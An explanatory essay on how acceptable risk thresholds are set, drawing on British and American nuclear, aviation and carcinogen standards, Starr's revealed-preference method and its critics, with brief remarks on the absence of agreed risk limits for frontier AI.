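# Acceptable risk from powerful technologies: how public statements and normalisation set the limit

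## What an acceptable risk threshold is, and who sets it

An acceptable risk threshold is a stated level of danger above which somebody has to act and below which an activity may continue despite the remaining danger. Regulators of nuclear power, aviation and other hazardous industries have used such thresholds, usually numerical, for decades. For a member of the British public, the limit is a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of dying because of a nuclear site or any other large industrial plant. People who run artificial intelligence (AI) companies have publicly estimated the chance of the technology ending in catastrophe, but there is no agreed limit to compare their estimates with. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, observed that legislatures, rule-making bodies and civil society have yet to settle how much risk from AI they will tolerate.

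### The basic terms

Safeguards rarely remove a danger completely. The risk that remains is called residual risk, and a risk threshold is a test of whether it is acceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual process. An organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk, looks for hazards, estimates their likelihood and consequences, compares the estimates with the criteria, and adds safeguards until the residual risk meets them. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues that thresholds help to prevent motivated reasoning about what is acceptable. The criteria come first because a company that sets them after paying for a product has a strong incentive to choose a threshold that the product meets.

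Most of the remaining vocabulary comes from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Britain. In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor, recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk so that the public, experts and Parliament could comment on them. *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992), the revised version of HSE's response, distinguishes "tolerable" from "acceptable" risk. People tolerate a risk when they live with it for a benefit, trust that somebody is controlling it properly, and expect it to be reduced further where possible. They accept a risk when they will take it "pretty well as it is".

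HSE then drew two lines. The upper one separates tolerable risk from unacceptable risk, and is a yearly chance of death of 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for the public. The lower one is 1 in a million for both, and a risk below it is broadly acceptable, meaning that regulators do not normally ask for more safety measures. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers major chemical hazards, says that a risk between the two lines is tolerable only if it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The operator must keep adding safety measures until the money, time or trouble needed for the next one would be grossly out of proportion to the risk it removes. An operator whose plant has a risk of 1 in 20,000 has therefore met the upper limit, but may still be breaking the law if a cheap valve would have reduced the risk to 1 in 50,000. The legal duty continues below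 1 in a million, although the regulator will seldom pursue it there.

All these figures describe individual risk, the chance that one particular person dies. Societal risk, the chance of an event that kills many people at once, needs its own limit.

### What one in a million amounts to

HSE compared a risk of 1 in a million to the chance of picking one specific grain from a pound of sugar, which holds about a million grains. The risk looks different when multiplied by a population. If each of 68 million people, roughly the population of the UK, bears a 1 in a million risk of death a year, the expected toll is 68,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 68 deaths a year. The table shows the same calculation for other levels of risk. The comparisons in its middle column are HSE's, from 1992.

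| Yearly risk of death per person | What stands at that level | Deaths a year if 68 million people bore it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | Limit for the public from any large industrial plant; average risk of dying in a traffic accident | 6,800 |
| 1 in 100,000 | Benchmark for a new nuclear power station | 680 |
| 1 in 1 million | Broadly acceptable risk; electrocution at home | 68 |
| 1 in 10 million | Lightning | about 7 |

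The right-hand column is meant to illustrate the size of the numbers, not to forecast deaths or injuries. HSE estimated that the risk is at or near 1 in a million for most people living near a modern nuclear station, and far lower for people elsewhere in the country.

Now suppose that, instead of 68 separate fatal accidents a year, there is a yearly chance of 1 in a million of a single event that would kill all 68 million people. Each person's yearly risk and the expected toll of 68 deaths a year are unchanged. Hardly anybody would call the two situations equivalent, but a limit on individual risk would permit both or neither. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Britain's nuclear regulator, therefore has a separate test for large accidents. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a draft for consultation, puts the upper line for an accident that kills 100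 or more people at 1 in 100,000 a year, ten times stricter than the line for the death of any one person in an accident, and the lower line at 1 in 10 million. The catastrophes that AI developers talk about are societal risks in this sense.

### Size, toleration and justification

Arguments about acceptable risk involve three separate questions: how large a risk is, how large a risk people will tolerate, and how large a risk is justified. People often answer one of these questions with evidence about another.

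Any figure for the size of a risk is an estimate, with some uncertainty. In 1988 HSE put the yearly chance of an uncontrolled release from a modern reactor between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000. By 1992 it said the chance of a large release was significantly lower than 1 in 100,000. That figure still rested partly on judgement. Operators misunderstand the state of their plant as badly as they did at Three Mile Island too rarely for anyone to calculate a frequency. HSE concluded only that such factors should raise the chance of a large release less than tenfold.

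A risk is tolerated if people put up with it. HSE noted that more than 5,000 road deaths a year did not stop anyone from using the roads, and that people seemed readier to tolerate deaths from electricity in the home, about 40 a year, than those from a more insidious hazard such as poisoning. People also demand far lower levels of risk when others impose it on them than when they choose it. Such evidence shows what people tolerate, but not why. They may have weighed the risk, never heard the figure, or had no way to avoid it.

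Whether a risk is justified depends on the benefits, who receives them, and what the alternatives are. A dam endangers the people who live near it but also benefits people further away, and accident statistics cannot show whether that is fair. Koessler and colleagues list the trade-offs that anyone setting a limit for AI would face: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and how to handle uncertainty about all of these.

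A dispute over nuclear power shows that the questions can have different answers. Michael Barnes QC, who held the inquiry into a proposed station at Hinkley Point, largely accepted HSE's account of the risks but wanted a limit for the public of 1 in 100,000 a year, ten times stricter than HSE's. HSE replied that his figure was in effect the condition on which he found one station acceptable, not a ceiling for every plant in the country. It kept 1 in 10,000 as the general limit and adopted his figure as the benchmark for new nuclear stations, reasoning that a new station could broadly achieve it.

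### Rules, estimates and remarks

A number spoken or printed in public may be a formal rule, a considered estimate or a casual statement, and its authority varies accordingly.

A formal rule creates an obligation for someone. British regulations set legal limits on radiation doses, and a nuclear operator that breaks the conditions of its site licence faces enforcement. But some numbers in official documents are not rules. ONR states that its risk framework, which includes the 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million figures, has no legal status. The framework guides inspectors on where to focus and where to consider enforcement. The legal duty is to make risks as low as reasonably practicable, without a numerical limit.

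A considered estimate, such as HSE's figures for a large release, comes with a method that other people can check. The figures are evidence about the risk, as good as the analysis behind them, but they don't give anyone permission to take it. An engineer who estimates the chance of an accident at 1 in 100,000 has not said that this chance is tolerable.

A casual statement is a remark that someone in authority makes in an interview, speech or post, rather than as policy or an assessed estimate. It has no legal force and no published working. It may still be sincere and well informed, and listeners tend to give it some of the authority of the speaker's position. If the head of an AI company told an interviewer that the chance of catastrophe was one in ten, the audience would learn roughly what the speaker believed, but not whether the speaker thought that risk acceptable. The company's conduct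 is a better indication of what it accepts, because, as Koessler and colleagues point out, companies necessarily accept some level of risk whenever they decide to start a large training run or release a model.

### Normalisation in organisations and in societies

Over time, people may stop asking whether a remaining risk is acceptable. Normalisation means that people stop noticing and questioning a risk because it has become familiar. The word covers two processes that call for different evidence.

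When staff in an organisation depart from a safety expectation and nothing bad follows, the departure can become the new expectation. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. Under ONR's draft, an operator may run a site at heightened risk for a limited period, for example to fix a fault, if it can justify doing so. Normalisation could take hold if the operator repeatedly extends that period because it has not finished the work, and ONR advises inspectors to be cautious when this happens.

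An auditor can detect normalisation within an organisation by comparing practice with the organisation's own rules, but a whole society often has no written standard to compare against. In a society, the danger may stay the same while people pay less attention to it, as with yearly road deaths that no longer make the news. Familiarity with a risk is not always an error. HSE thought that people can judge the chances of everyday activities from experience, and someone who has driven for twenty years does know something about driving, but nobody has that experience with a new technology yet.

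### Who can set the limit

In the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, Parliament required British employers to protect their workers and other people "so far as is reasonably practicable", but it set no numerical limit on risk. The meaning of that phrase comes from the courts. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal ruled that an employer must avert a risk unless the sacrifice involved would be grossly disproportionate to it. The European Commission later argued before the European Court of Justice that the qualification fell short of European law, which it said gave employers an absolute duty. The court dismissed the case in 2007. A ruling for the Commission would have cast doubt on the idea that some remaining risk is tolerable.

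HSE wrote that Parliament and the public, not the regulatory authorities, should weigh the benefits of nuclear power against its risks. It invited comments on its first version and published them. But HSE, the regulator, chose the numbers itself, including the figure of 1 in 10,000, which is still in use.

The UK government's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), by a taskforce under John Fingleton, has challenged that arrangement. It blamed regulators for overly conservative and costly decisions and recommended that the government, rather than individual regulators, define the national standard for tolerable risk. Ministers replied on 16 March 2026 with the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Government Response to the Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2026). In their statement to the UK Parliament, they promised an independent expert panel on how regulators and industry interpret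 the tolerability framework. While consulting on its draft in July, ONR (2026) said it would update its own framework once it had the panel's findings.

ONR proposed raising several of the radiation doses below which its inspectors stop asking for improvements. For a person outside the site, the threshold in normal operation would rise fivefold, from 0.02 to 0.1 millisieverts a year. ONR defended this increase as proportionate and consistent with how accurately such doses can be measured. It also renamed its "numerical targets" as "risk indicators".

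The taskforce's recommendation has a reasonable democratic basis, since ministers, unlike inspectors, answer to voters. But the taskforce also wants nuclear projects built faster and more cheaply, so the body that set the safety standard would also have a stake in the building programme. In its 1992 account, HSE stressed that the regulators were effectively independent of government departments.

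Companies largely decide how much risk from AI is acceptable. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues found that developers of the most advanced systems did not appear to have clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept. The limits that developers had defined were capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability that trigger specified safeguards.

Sometimes nobody sets the limit. HSE observed that an accident at some French reactors could in principle affect southern Britain, but that it could not include those reactors in its calculations. It described the risk from them and from Britain's existing reactors as "in effect one which exists and is accepted".

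### Starr's division of labour

According to Khlaaf and Myers West, Chauncey Starr, an American engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and became a pioneer of probabilistic risk analysis, believed that technologists in a democracy should only quantify risk. Decision-makers who can take public values into account should then choose the limit. Starr regarded technical experts making that choice as a sign of an autocratic society. The Open University similarly teaches that scientists measure risks and explain them clearly, while society as a whole determines what is tolerable, with no group entitled to a privileged say.

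The principle is attractive because knowing how a reactor works doesn't make anyone better at judging how many deaths its electricity is worth, but it is harder to follow than it looks. Starr himself recommended an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, the same 1 in 10,000, though he was only recommending the limit, not imposing it.

Measuring risk already involves value judgements. HSE explained that a person who dies of a radiation-induced cancer typically loses about 15 years of life, and a person who dies in an accident about 35. An analyst who counts deaths treats the two as equal, while one who counts years lost gives the cancer death a weight of 15/35, or about 0.43, and so reports less than half the risk from the same long-term exposure. Neither is wrong about radiation. HSE counted deaths to allow comparison, and warned its readers of the bias.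 Most people who later repeat such a figure will not know that it depends on this choice.

Separating the measurement of risk from the decision about how much to accept is harder for AI, because current risk estimates are highly unreliable, according to Koessler and colleagues. Khlaaf and Myers West, who write mainly about military uses, accuse AI companies and some AI safety organisations of taking over decisions that belong to democratic bodies. Koessler and colleagues agree that regulators have the most legitimacy to define risk thresholds, but they advise companies to define their own now and to use them for setting capability thresholds rather than as a strict rule for decisions. Starr would presumably have objected to a company choosing the figure. But a company that releases a model accepts some level of risk whether or not it states one, and if it does, outsiders can at least dispute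 the figure.

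## Setting limits for new risks by comparing them with old ones

One way to set a limit for a new technology is to require it to be no worse than the dangers people already live with. Starr gave this approach its best-known mathematical form in a 1969 article in *Science*, although he thought that technologists should leave the choice of a limit to others. He reasoned that a society arrives at an acceptable balance between a technology's benefits and the deaths it causes by trial, error and correction. If so, an analyst can find that balance in accident statistics without asking anyone. Researchers use "revealed preference" for what they infer from people's past behaviour and "expressed preference" for what people say they prefer when asked.

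### How Starr read a limit from accident records

Starr measured risk in deaths per hour of exposure, which let him compare activities that take up very different amounts of people's time. At one death per million hours, someone exposed day and night has about a 1 in 114 chance of dying each year, while someone exposed for 100 hours a year has a 1 in 10,000 chance.

He then valued the benefit of each activity in dollars per person. For activities that people choose, such as skiing, he used what participants spent on them. For activities that people cannot easily avoid, such as using the electricity supply, he estimated how much the activity added to their income. *Revealed Preferences* (Otway and Cohen, 1975) gives his calculation for electricity. Starr used the link between a country's energy use and its economic output, and assumed that 35% of the energy used in the United States went into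 generating electricity. He estimated that electricity added about $1,000 per person a year, almost a quarter of American output per head.

Finally, he plotted risk against benefit and drew one curve for voluntary activities and another for involuntary ones. A planner could estimate a new technology's benefit, then use the involuntary curve to find the risk that society had apparently accepted for a benefit of that size.

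Starr reported three patterns. The public seemed willing to accept voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. The accepted risk rose with about the cube of the benefit, so people would accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit. People also seemed to use the death rate from disease as a yardstick for other risks. For example, as driving became nearly universal in the United States, its risk per hour fell and then levelled off slightly below the risk from disease. Starr thought this level probably represented "a true societal judgment".

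Starr also applied the approach to nuclear power. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg described the calculation in a newspaper column in January 1970. Starr had counted four deaths a year for each conventional power station of a million kilowatts, and he used that toll as the criterion for a nuclear station. A nuclear accident that caused ten fatal cancers would meet the criterion if it happened no more than once every two and a half years, which averages four deaths a year. No company could afford to lose a reactor that often. The owner would need the plant to last at least 30 years, so financial losses would set a stricter limit than deaths. Starr cared most about this last point, and objected that he had been describing the trade-offs society makes, not advocating nuclear power or any criterion.

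By 1981, when the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was looking for a safety goal for reactors, he was proposing criteria. The NRC's history of that search, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025), records his reasoning. He set his upper limit at 1 in 10,000 a year to match the normally accepted risks of routine living. He wanted designers to aim for 1 in 100 million, about a hundredth of the smallest risk that natural hazards pose to everyone. The factor of 10,000 between the two figures left room for errors in the risk estimates.

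### A second look at the same data

Otway and Cohen, who worked on a joint project of the International Atomic Energy Agency, were struck by how neat Starr's results were. They fitted curves to his original data points by computer to see whether they would find the same cubic relationship.

| Data | Risk rises with this power of benefit | Change in risk when benefit doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Starr's reading | 3 | 8 times |
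| Voluntary activities, refitted | 1.8 | 3.5 times |
| Involuntary activities, refitted | about 6 | 64 times |
| Miners' pay above a basic wage, refitted | about 1 | 2 times |

Starr found that accident rates in mining rose with about the cube of the wage. Otway and Cohen objected that most of a miner's wage pays for ordinary work, since people in safe jobs receive a wage too. When they subtracted $2.00 an hour, their estimate of basic pay in 1967, the relationship became linear. Suppose that one mine pays $2.50 an hour, and another, twice as dangerous, pays $3.00. The wage is only 20% higher, so risk appears to rise with nearly its fourth power. After subtracting the basic $2.00, the extra pay is 50 cents in the first mine and $1.00 in the second, so pay and risk both double. Even the linear relationship may be a chance result of the sample. Larger coal mines generally paid more than smaller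 ones, although the smaller mines were more dangerous, and an earlier study that included other kinds of mining found no clear relationship.

The ratio of 1,000 between voluntary and involuntary risks was also poorly supported, because the refitted curves for the two kinds of activity cross and the gap between them depends on where it is measured. Otway and Cohen agreed that people care about control and about being able to avoid a danger, but thought any single number for the difference speculative. As for disease, they pointed out that Americans' disposable income grew about fourfold while participation in motoring grew about sevenfold. People may have bought cars because they could afford them, regardless of the death rate.

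The new exponents are no more trustworthy than the old one. The involuntary curve rests on three points, because Otway and Cohen dropped a fourth, natural hazards, to which Starr had assigned no benefit. They said that so few points did not justify computer-fitted curves. Their reanalysis shows that the data cannot settle how accepted risk varies with benefit. For example, they valued the benefit of electricity at about $100 per person by counting the utilities' sales, while Starr valued it at $1,000 by counting the output that depends on electricity. On a cubic curve, a tenfold change in benefit changes the accepted risk a thousandfold, which is as large as the difference Starr found between voluntary and involuntary risks.

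Starr had called his results "interesting points" and added caveats. Otway and Cohen worried mostly about readers who cited his results without the caveats and treated them almost as laws of human behaviour.

### Asking people instead

In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues tested Starr's assumption by asking 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to rate the risk, benefit and acceptable level of risk of 30 activities and technologies. The participants also rated the risks on nine characteristics, including whether people take them voluntarily.

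The participants generally thought current risks were too high, and the risks they perceived had little systematic relationship to the benefits they perceived. If society had already found an acceptable balance, participants should have been broadly content with current risks and seen greater benefits where they saw greater risks. That relationship appeared only when the researchers used the levels of risk that participants called acceptable. They would tolerate more risk from activities they considered more beneficial.

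Starr was therefore partly right, since people do seem to trade risk against benefit. But his method only works if existing risks reflect that trade-off, and these participants saw it only in the risk levels they would have preferred. In *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein reported that later surveys consistently found the same dissatisfaction with current risk levels, which they took as a sign that people do not think markets and regulators have struck the right balance.

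The surveys also cast doubt on the special importance Starr gave to voluntariness, since familiarity, control, fairness, knowledge of the risk and the potential for catastrophe all seemed to affect what people would accept. Slovic and colleagues noted that lay people can estimate yearly deaths tolerably well when asked to, so ignorance of the death toll does not explain this. When asked about "risk", lay people also consider other things, whereas experts' answers closely follow the expected number of deaths. Lay people may therefore judge two technologies with equal death rates to be unequally risky. Participants put nuclear power at or near the extreme on every undesirable characteristic, but rated X-rays, which also involve radiation, as far more familiar and less dreaded.

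The 1978 study surveyed seventy-six members of one civic group, who cannot speak for a country, and they gave up nothing by telling a researcher that a risk should be lower. Shrader-Frechette, in *Risk-Cost-Benefit Methodology and Equal Protection*, noted the standard complaint that what people say about risks often appears inconsistent with what they do. The study cannot supply a better set of limits, but it does make it hard to argue that people are satisfied with the risks they have.

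### A thousandth of existing risks: the American nuclear goals

While researchers argued over Starr's curves, regulators were already setting limits by comparison. In 1954 the US Congress required "adequate protection" from nuclear power without defining it. For two decades officials licensed reactors without calculating the remaining risk, because they had no method for doing so until the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. After the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in 1979, a presidential commission told the NRC to explain how safe it wanted reactors to be.

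The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the NRC's panel of outside experts, drafted the first set of goals in 1980, comparing nuclear power with coal. It estimated that pollution from a coal-fired plant killed between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours, a little more than one large station generates in a year. The committee proposed that a nuclear plant should never cause more than 10 delayed cancer deaths for the same output, and should aim for fewer than two.

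The NRC chose a broader comparison. It wanted nuclear plants to add no significant risk to the life of anyone nearby. It defined "significant" numerically in a 1982 draft, which it revised for a trial in 1983 and finalised in 1986. Under the 1983 version, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents, and the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes.

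Suppose, in round numbers, that other accidents kill 5 people in every 10,000 each year and that cancer kills 20 in every 10,000. The limits are then:

- prompt death: 5/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 5 in 10 million, or 1 in 2 million a year
- cancer: 20/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 2 in a million, or 1 in 500,000 a year

The limit for prompt deaths applies to the average person within a mile of the site boundary, and the one for cancer deaths applies to the population within 50 miles. Because the cancer limit is a risk per person, the number of deaths it allows rises with the population. A yearly risk of 2 in a million allows an average of two deaths a year if a million people live within 50 miles, and twenty if ten million do.

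The comparison gave regulators the existing risk, but they had to judge what fraction of it a plant could add. The accident and cancer statistics don't show that an addition becomes significant at 0.1%, and many commenters from industry thought 1% more appropriate. NRC's history describes widely differing proposals. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade association, wanted to limit individual risk to 1 in 100,000 a year. Two engineers at the reactor company General Atomic offered a choice of limits for accidents with a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000. A "balanced" policy would allow such an accident to cause 100 fatal cancers, and a stricter one would allow 0.1.

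The NRC also proposed that the chance of a large-scale core melt, in which the reactor fuel melts, should be less than 1 in 10,000 per year of operation. It set this separate figure because estimates of what happens after a melt were especially uncertain. The trade association had proposed the same number for serious core damage, so that an accident as serious as Three Mile Island would happen no more than about once in several decades across the whole industry. With 200 reactors, a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 each gives one such accident every 50 years on average.

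These goals are precise but have limited legal force. Travers (2001), in *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*, told the commissioners that the 1986 policy was not a regulation, though it had influenced regulatory decisions, mainly through the guidelines for deciding when existing plants need improvements. The 1983 version left out sabotage because there was no basis for measuring its risk, so the total the NRC compared with other dangers did not include every way a reactor could kill people.

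### One in a billion flight hours

Aviation regulators compared new aircraft with older ones. Their best-known limit is that each catastrophic failure condition must have a probability below 1 in a billion per flight hour. Such a condition is a fault or combination of faults that would normally destroy the aircraft and kill many of the people on board. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, an internet forum post, lists this figure with limits from many other industries.

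The limit comes from the past rate of serious accidents, the share of them due to failures of aircraft systems, and an assumed number of ways in which those systems could fail catastrophically. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Take a past rate of one serious accident per million flight hours.
2. If one in ten of those accidents results from a system failure, such failures cause one accident per 10 million hours.
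3. Require new aircraft to do no worse than this in total.
4. Assume that an aircraft has 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and share the total equally among them: 1 in 10 million ÷ 100 = 1 in a billion.

The number 100 is an assumption. An aircraft with 1,000 such conditions, each exactly at the limit, would still comply but would have ten times the intended accident rate.

This derivation takes the industry's own record as the standard that new designs have to match. It needs no claim about what passengers accept, and they may have thought the old rate too high. But it does need a long record of accidents, which the makers of a new technology, such as advanced AI, do not have. And since the limit is a rate per hour, the number of accidents can grow with traffic. At one accident from system failures per 10 million hours, a fleet can expect one such accident a year if it flies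 10 million hours annually, and ten if it flies 100 million.

### From Sizewell B to one in ten thousand

When HSE drew up the guidelines that Layfield had called for after the Sizewell B inquiry, it too looked to the risks people already ran.

HSE first set the upper limit for workers at a yearly chance of death of 1 in 1,000, which it judged to be about the most that British workers ordinarily accepted. It divided that figure by ten for members of the public, who have not taken a job at the plant and are not paid for the danger, to get the limit of 1 in 10,000.

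HSE's division by ten, like Starr's factor of 1,000, allows for the difference between a risk people take on and a risk others impose on them. Starr's factor is a hundred times larger. A quarry worker who needs the wages is less free than a skier to refuse the risk, which may justify part of the gap. Still, HSE could not have derived the factor of ten from any set of statistics.

### From living with a risk to finding it acceptable

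Anyone who argues that a new risk is acceptable because people lived with an old one of the same size has to show both that people accepted the old risk and that their acceptance makes the new one acceptable.

Engelmann and Renn's *On the Methodology of Cost-Benefit Analysis and Risk Perception* sets three conditions for counting past exposure to a risk as acceptance of it: people had exact information about the risk before the decision, the technology came into use through a rational decision, and society consented. Engelmann and Renn, who worked at a West German nuclear laboratory and were not hostile to the technology, concluded that history does not meet these conditions.

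First, accident records count actual deaths, but, as Otway and Cohen pointed out, they cannot show how people perceived the danger when they made their choices. A family that moved close to a coal-fired power station before anyone had estimated the deaths from its smoke could not have weighed those deaths against the electricity. The family's presence there may be evidence only about rents and jobs.

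Even well-informed people may not base their decisions on probabilities. In an early survey on nuclear power, Engelmann and Renn found that the probability of a consequence had little influence on people's decisions, while its mere possibility had much more. They warned that the result was not yet representative. If it holds more widely, Starr's curves would assign a precise probability to choices that people made with almost no regard for probability.

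Consent is the more serious difficulty. Lederberg wrote that he could reduce his own risk from household electricity by paying for safe wiring and taking care of his appliances, but that he could not protect himself from a nuclear accident in this way: "I am not sure where I could emigrate." Starr replied that home wiring was irrelevant, because people use electricity at home whichever kind of station generates it. His reply is correct about power stations, but Lederberg's argument also applies to coal-fired stations, whose neighbours could not pay to avoid the smoke either. The deaths used as the criterion therefore came from a risk that people had little power to refuse.

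Starr's own article applied his scale to the Vietnam War, assuming that Americans expected some long-term benefit from it. He found that the war's risk to society as a whole was not substantially different from the average risk from disease. Many of the soldiers were conscripts, so a method that counts their deaths as part of a balance society had accepted is measuring what a government could impose. Starr saw at least part of this problem, since he cautioned that authorities or dogma could influence the public's acceptance of involuntary risks. To that extent, a limit drawn from past acceptance also reflects what officials told people at the time.

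Even if people knowingly and freely accepted a risk in the past, that doesn't make a similar risk acceptable now. Shrader-Frechette observed that the method treats past behaviour as a standard, "whether it was good or bad, or right or wrong". People may have accepted a danger because nobody knew how to reduce it, or because they were too poor to pay for something safer. Otway and Cohen argued that technology itself changes society quickly, so attitudes in one period may not predict those in the next.

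Engelmann and Renn also noted that the drawbacks of a large project fall mainly on the people living next to it, while public agencies average them over the whole population. A resident can therefore rationally oppose a project that benefits the country, and it would be a mistake to call that view a misperception of risk.

### Small risks added together

Engelmann and Renn also objected that new risks can add up to a large total even if each is tiny compared with the old ones.

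If the limit for each new technology is 0.1% of existing risk, one technology at the limit makes almost no difference to anybody. But a hundred of them, each adding 0.1% to the same person's risk, raise it by 10%, and a thousand double it. The total grows faster if regulators recalculate the existing risk each time, because every risk they approve is then included in the baseline for the next comparison. After a thousand approvals, each adding a seemingly negligible 0.1%, the risk is about 2.7 times the original (1.001^1000).

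The NRC's figures have not grown in this way. According to *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, regulators still refer to absolute limits calculated from American death rates in the 1980s. This prevents the limits from rising with background risk, but they also have not become stricter where other risks have fallen since.

Aviation's method deals with part of the problem because it starts with a total risk for the aircraft and divides it among the possible failures. A society could in principle do the same by deciding how much total risk from technology a person should bear and giving each industry a share. It would then have to decide how large a share power stations and chemical plants each get, and which industry gives up part of its share when a new one arrives. Comparing each new technology separately with existing dangers lets regulators avoid these questions.

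### The case for consistency

Regulators kept making comparisons despite these many objections. Their best reason is that, without any common measure, a government may spend heavily on a danger that frightens people and neglect one that kills more of them. *Risk within Reason* argues that society overreacts to some risks and virtually ignores others. For example, it argues that trace amounts of carcinogens and the dangers of frontier technologies receive too much weight, while too little effort goes into reducing the risks of cars and diet.

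In the American debate over reactor safety, the Atomic Industrial Forum proposed spending up to $100 to prevent each person-rem, a unit of radiation dose added up over a population. It equated this with $1 million per life saved, which it considered comparable to the median for other health and safety measures. The NRC adopted $1,000 per person-rem for its trial, or $10 million per life by the same conversion. If other safety measures could save a life for $1 million, the last $10 million spent on a reactor would have saved ten people elsewhere instead of one. The Forum, a trade association, had an interest in the lower figure, but that does not make the arithmetic wrong.

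Comparison also works better when a new technology replaces an old one. If a nuclear plant with two expected deaths per 10 billion kilowatt-hours replaces a coal plant with ten, eight fewer people are expected to die for the same output. That is a reason to switch whether or not anyone had accepted the deaths from coal. The cumulation problem does not arise either, because the old risk goes away. If the nuclear plant is built in addition to the coal plant, the same comparison does not show that the added risk is acceptable.

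Regulators can make limits consistent only up to a point. Different industries state their limits per year, per flight hour, per rocket launch or per lifetime, and the units can mislead. The American standard for cancer from air pollution is 1 in a million over a lifetime for the general public. Spread over 70 years, that is 1 in 70 million a year, far below the British line of 1 in a million a year. Countries also set different limits for the same technology. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* lists a target for large releases from reactors of 1 in 100,000 a year in the United States and Japan, and 1 in 10 million in France and Russia. Different definitions of a large release may account for some of that gap, but a regulator who wanted to be consistent would first have to choose which country's target to match.

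Treating equal numbers of deaths as equally bad may also ignore things that matter to people. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards proposed giving extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once, by raising the number of early deaths to the power of 1.2. An accident that killed 1,000 people would then count as much as about 4,000 deaths in separate accidents. Slovic and colleagues doubted that any formula based on the number of deaths could capture an accident's effect on society. Three Mile Island caused no immediate deaths and few if any were expected later, yet it damaged the whole American nuclear industry. They suggested that such an accident matters partly because people take it as a sign of what else could go wrong.

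Comparison is still useful for finding inconsistent rules. If one rule costs $10 million for each life saved and another costs $1 million, a regulator has good reason to review both. Relaxing the expensive rule or tightening the cheap one would make them consistent, but comparing them doesn't show which is better.

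## How a number stated once becomes a standard by repetition

Regulators sometimes adopt a figure that somebody else used for another purpose, and people who quote it later leave out the conditions that came with it. After enough repetition, the figure can be mistaken for a limit that society chose. The best-documented example is the lifetime cancer risk of one in a million, which American agencies have applied to meat, pesticides and toxic waste. Two figures from physics never became rules, but scientists used them to explain why a risk was small enough to take. One was the chance of an atomic bomb igniting the atmosphere, and the other was the chance of a particle collider destroying the Earth.

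### One in 100 million, as an example

Shortly before Thanksgiving in 1959, news broke that some American cranberries contained traces of a cancer-causing weedkiller. The health secretary advised people not to buy any, and the scare nearly ruined the industry. *The Myth of 10-6 as a Definition of Acceptable Risk* (Kelly, 1991) traces the one-in-a-million (10-6) standard to this episode. The secretary asked the National Cancer Institute which carcinogens were safe and at what doses. The institute's director then asked Nathan Mantel, a biostatistician, how many laboratory animals it would take to establish that a substance was safe.

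In *"Safety" Testing of Carcinogenic Agents*, Mantel and Bryan (1961) argued that no experiment could prove absolute safety. If 100 mice receive a chemical and none develops a tumour, the true risk could still be as high as 4.5%. Showing directly that the risk was below 1 in 100 million would take about 460 million tumour-free mice. Researchers therefore have to test a high dose and calculate the effect of a much lower one, which requires a target level of risk. Mantel and Bryan suggested that one might, "for example", treat a risk of 1 in 100 million as "virtual safety", but added that other arbitrary definitions would do as conditions required. According to Kelly, Mantel replied "We just pulled it out of a hat" when someone asked how he had chosen the number.

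Mantel and Bryan assumed that each tenfold cut in dose moves the risk one standard deviation down the tail of a bell curve. A risk of 4.5% lies about 1.7 standard deviations below the middle, and a risk of 1 in 100 million about 5.6. The dose therefore has to be cut tenfold 3.9 times, to 1/8,300 of what the mice received. In most experiments, risk fell faster than this as the dose fell, so they expected their method to overestimate the risk at low doses.

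At least one early paper accepted the idea of virtual safety but rejected a single fixed number for it. *Proposal for Toxicity-Testing of Drugs* repeated the figure of 1 in 100 million but said the level should depend on what the drug was for. A risk of 1 in 100 might count as virtual safety for a cancer drug, while a decorative cosmetic might need a limit stricter than 1 in 100 million.

### How the figure became one in a million

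The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) needed a number because of an exception in food law. From 1958 the Delaney Clause prohibited any food additive that caused cancer in people or animals. Congress later allowed farmers to give carcinogenic drugs to livestock if inspectors could find "no residue" in the food. The main drug at issue was diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic hormone that made cattle grow faster.

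In *When Risk Assessment Came to Washington*, Rodricks (2019) recalled from his time as an FDA scientist that "no residue" meant, in practice, no residue that the available equipment could detect. FDA could therefore end up permitting more of a potent carcinogen than of a weak one because the potent one was harder to detect.

In the Federal Register (1973), FDA proposed to base the required sensitivity of the tests on risk. A test would have to detect the amount of a drug that a slightly modified version of Mantel and Bryan's method linked to a minimal risk. FDA gave 1 in 100 million as its example of a minimal risk and called the resulting level "arbitrary but conservative".

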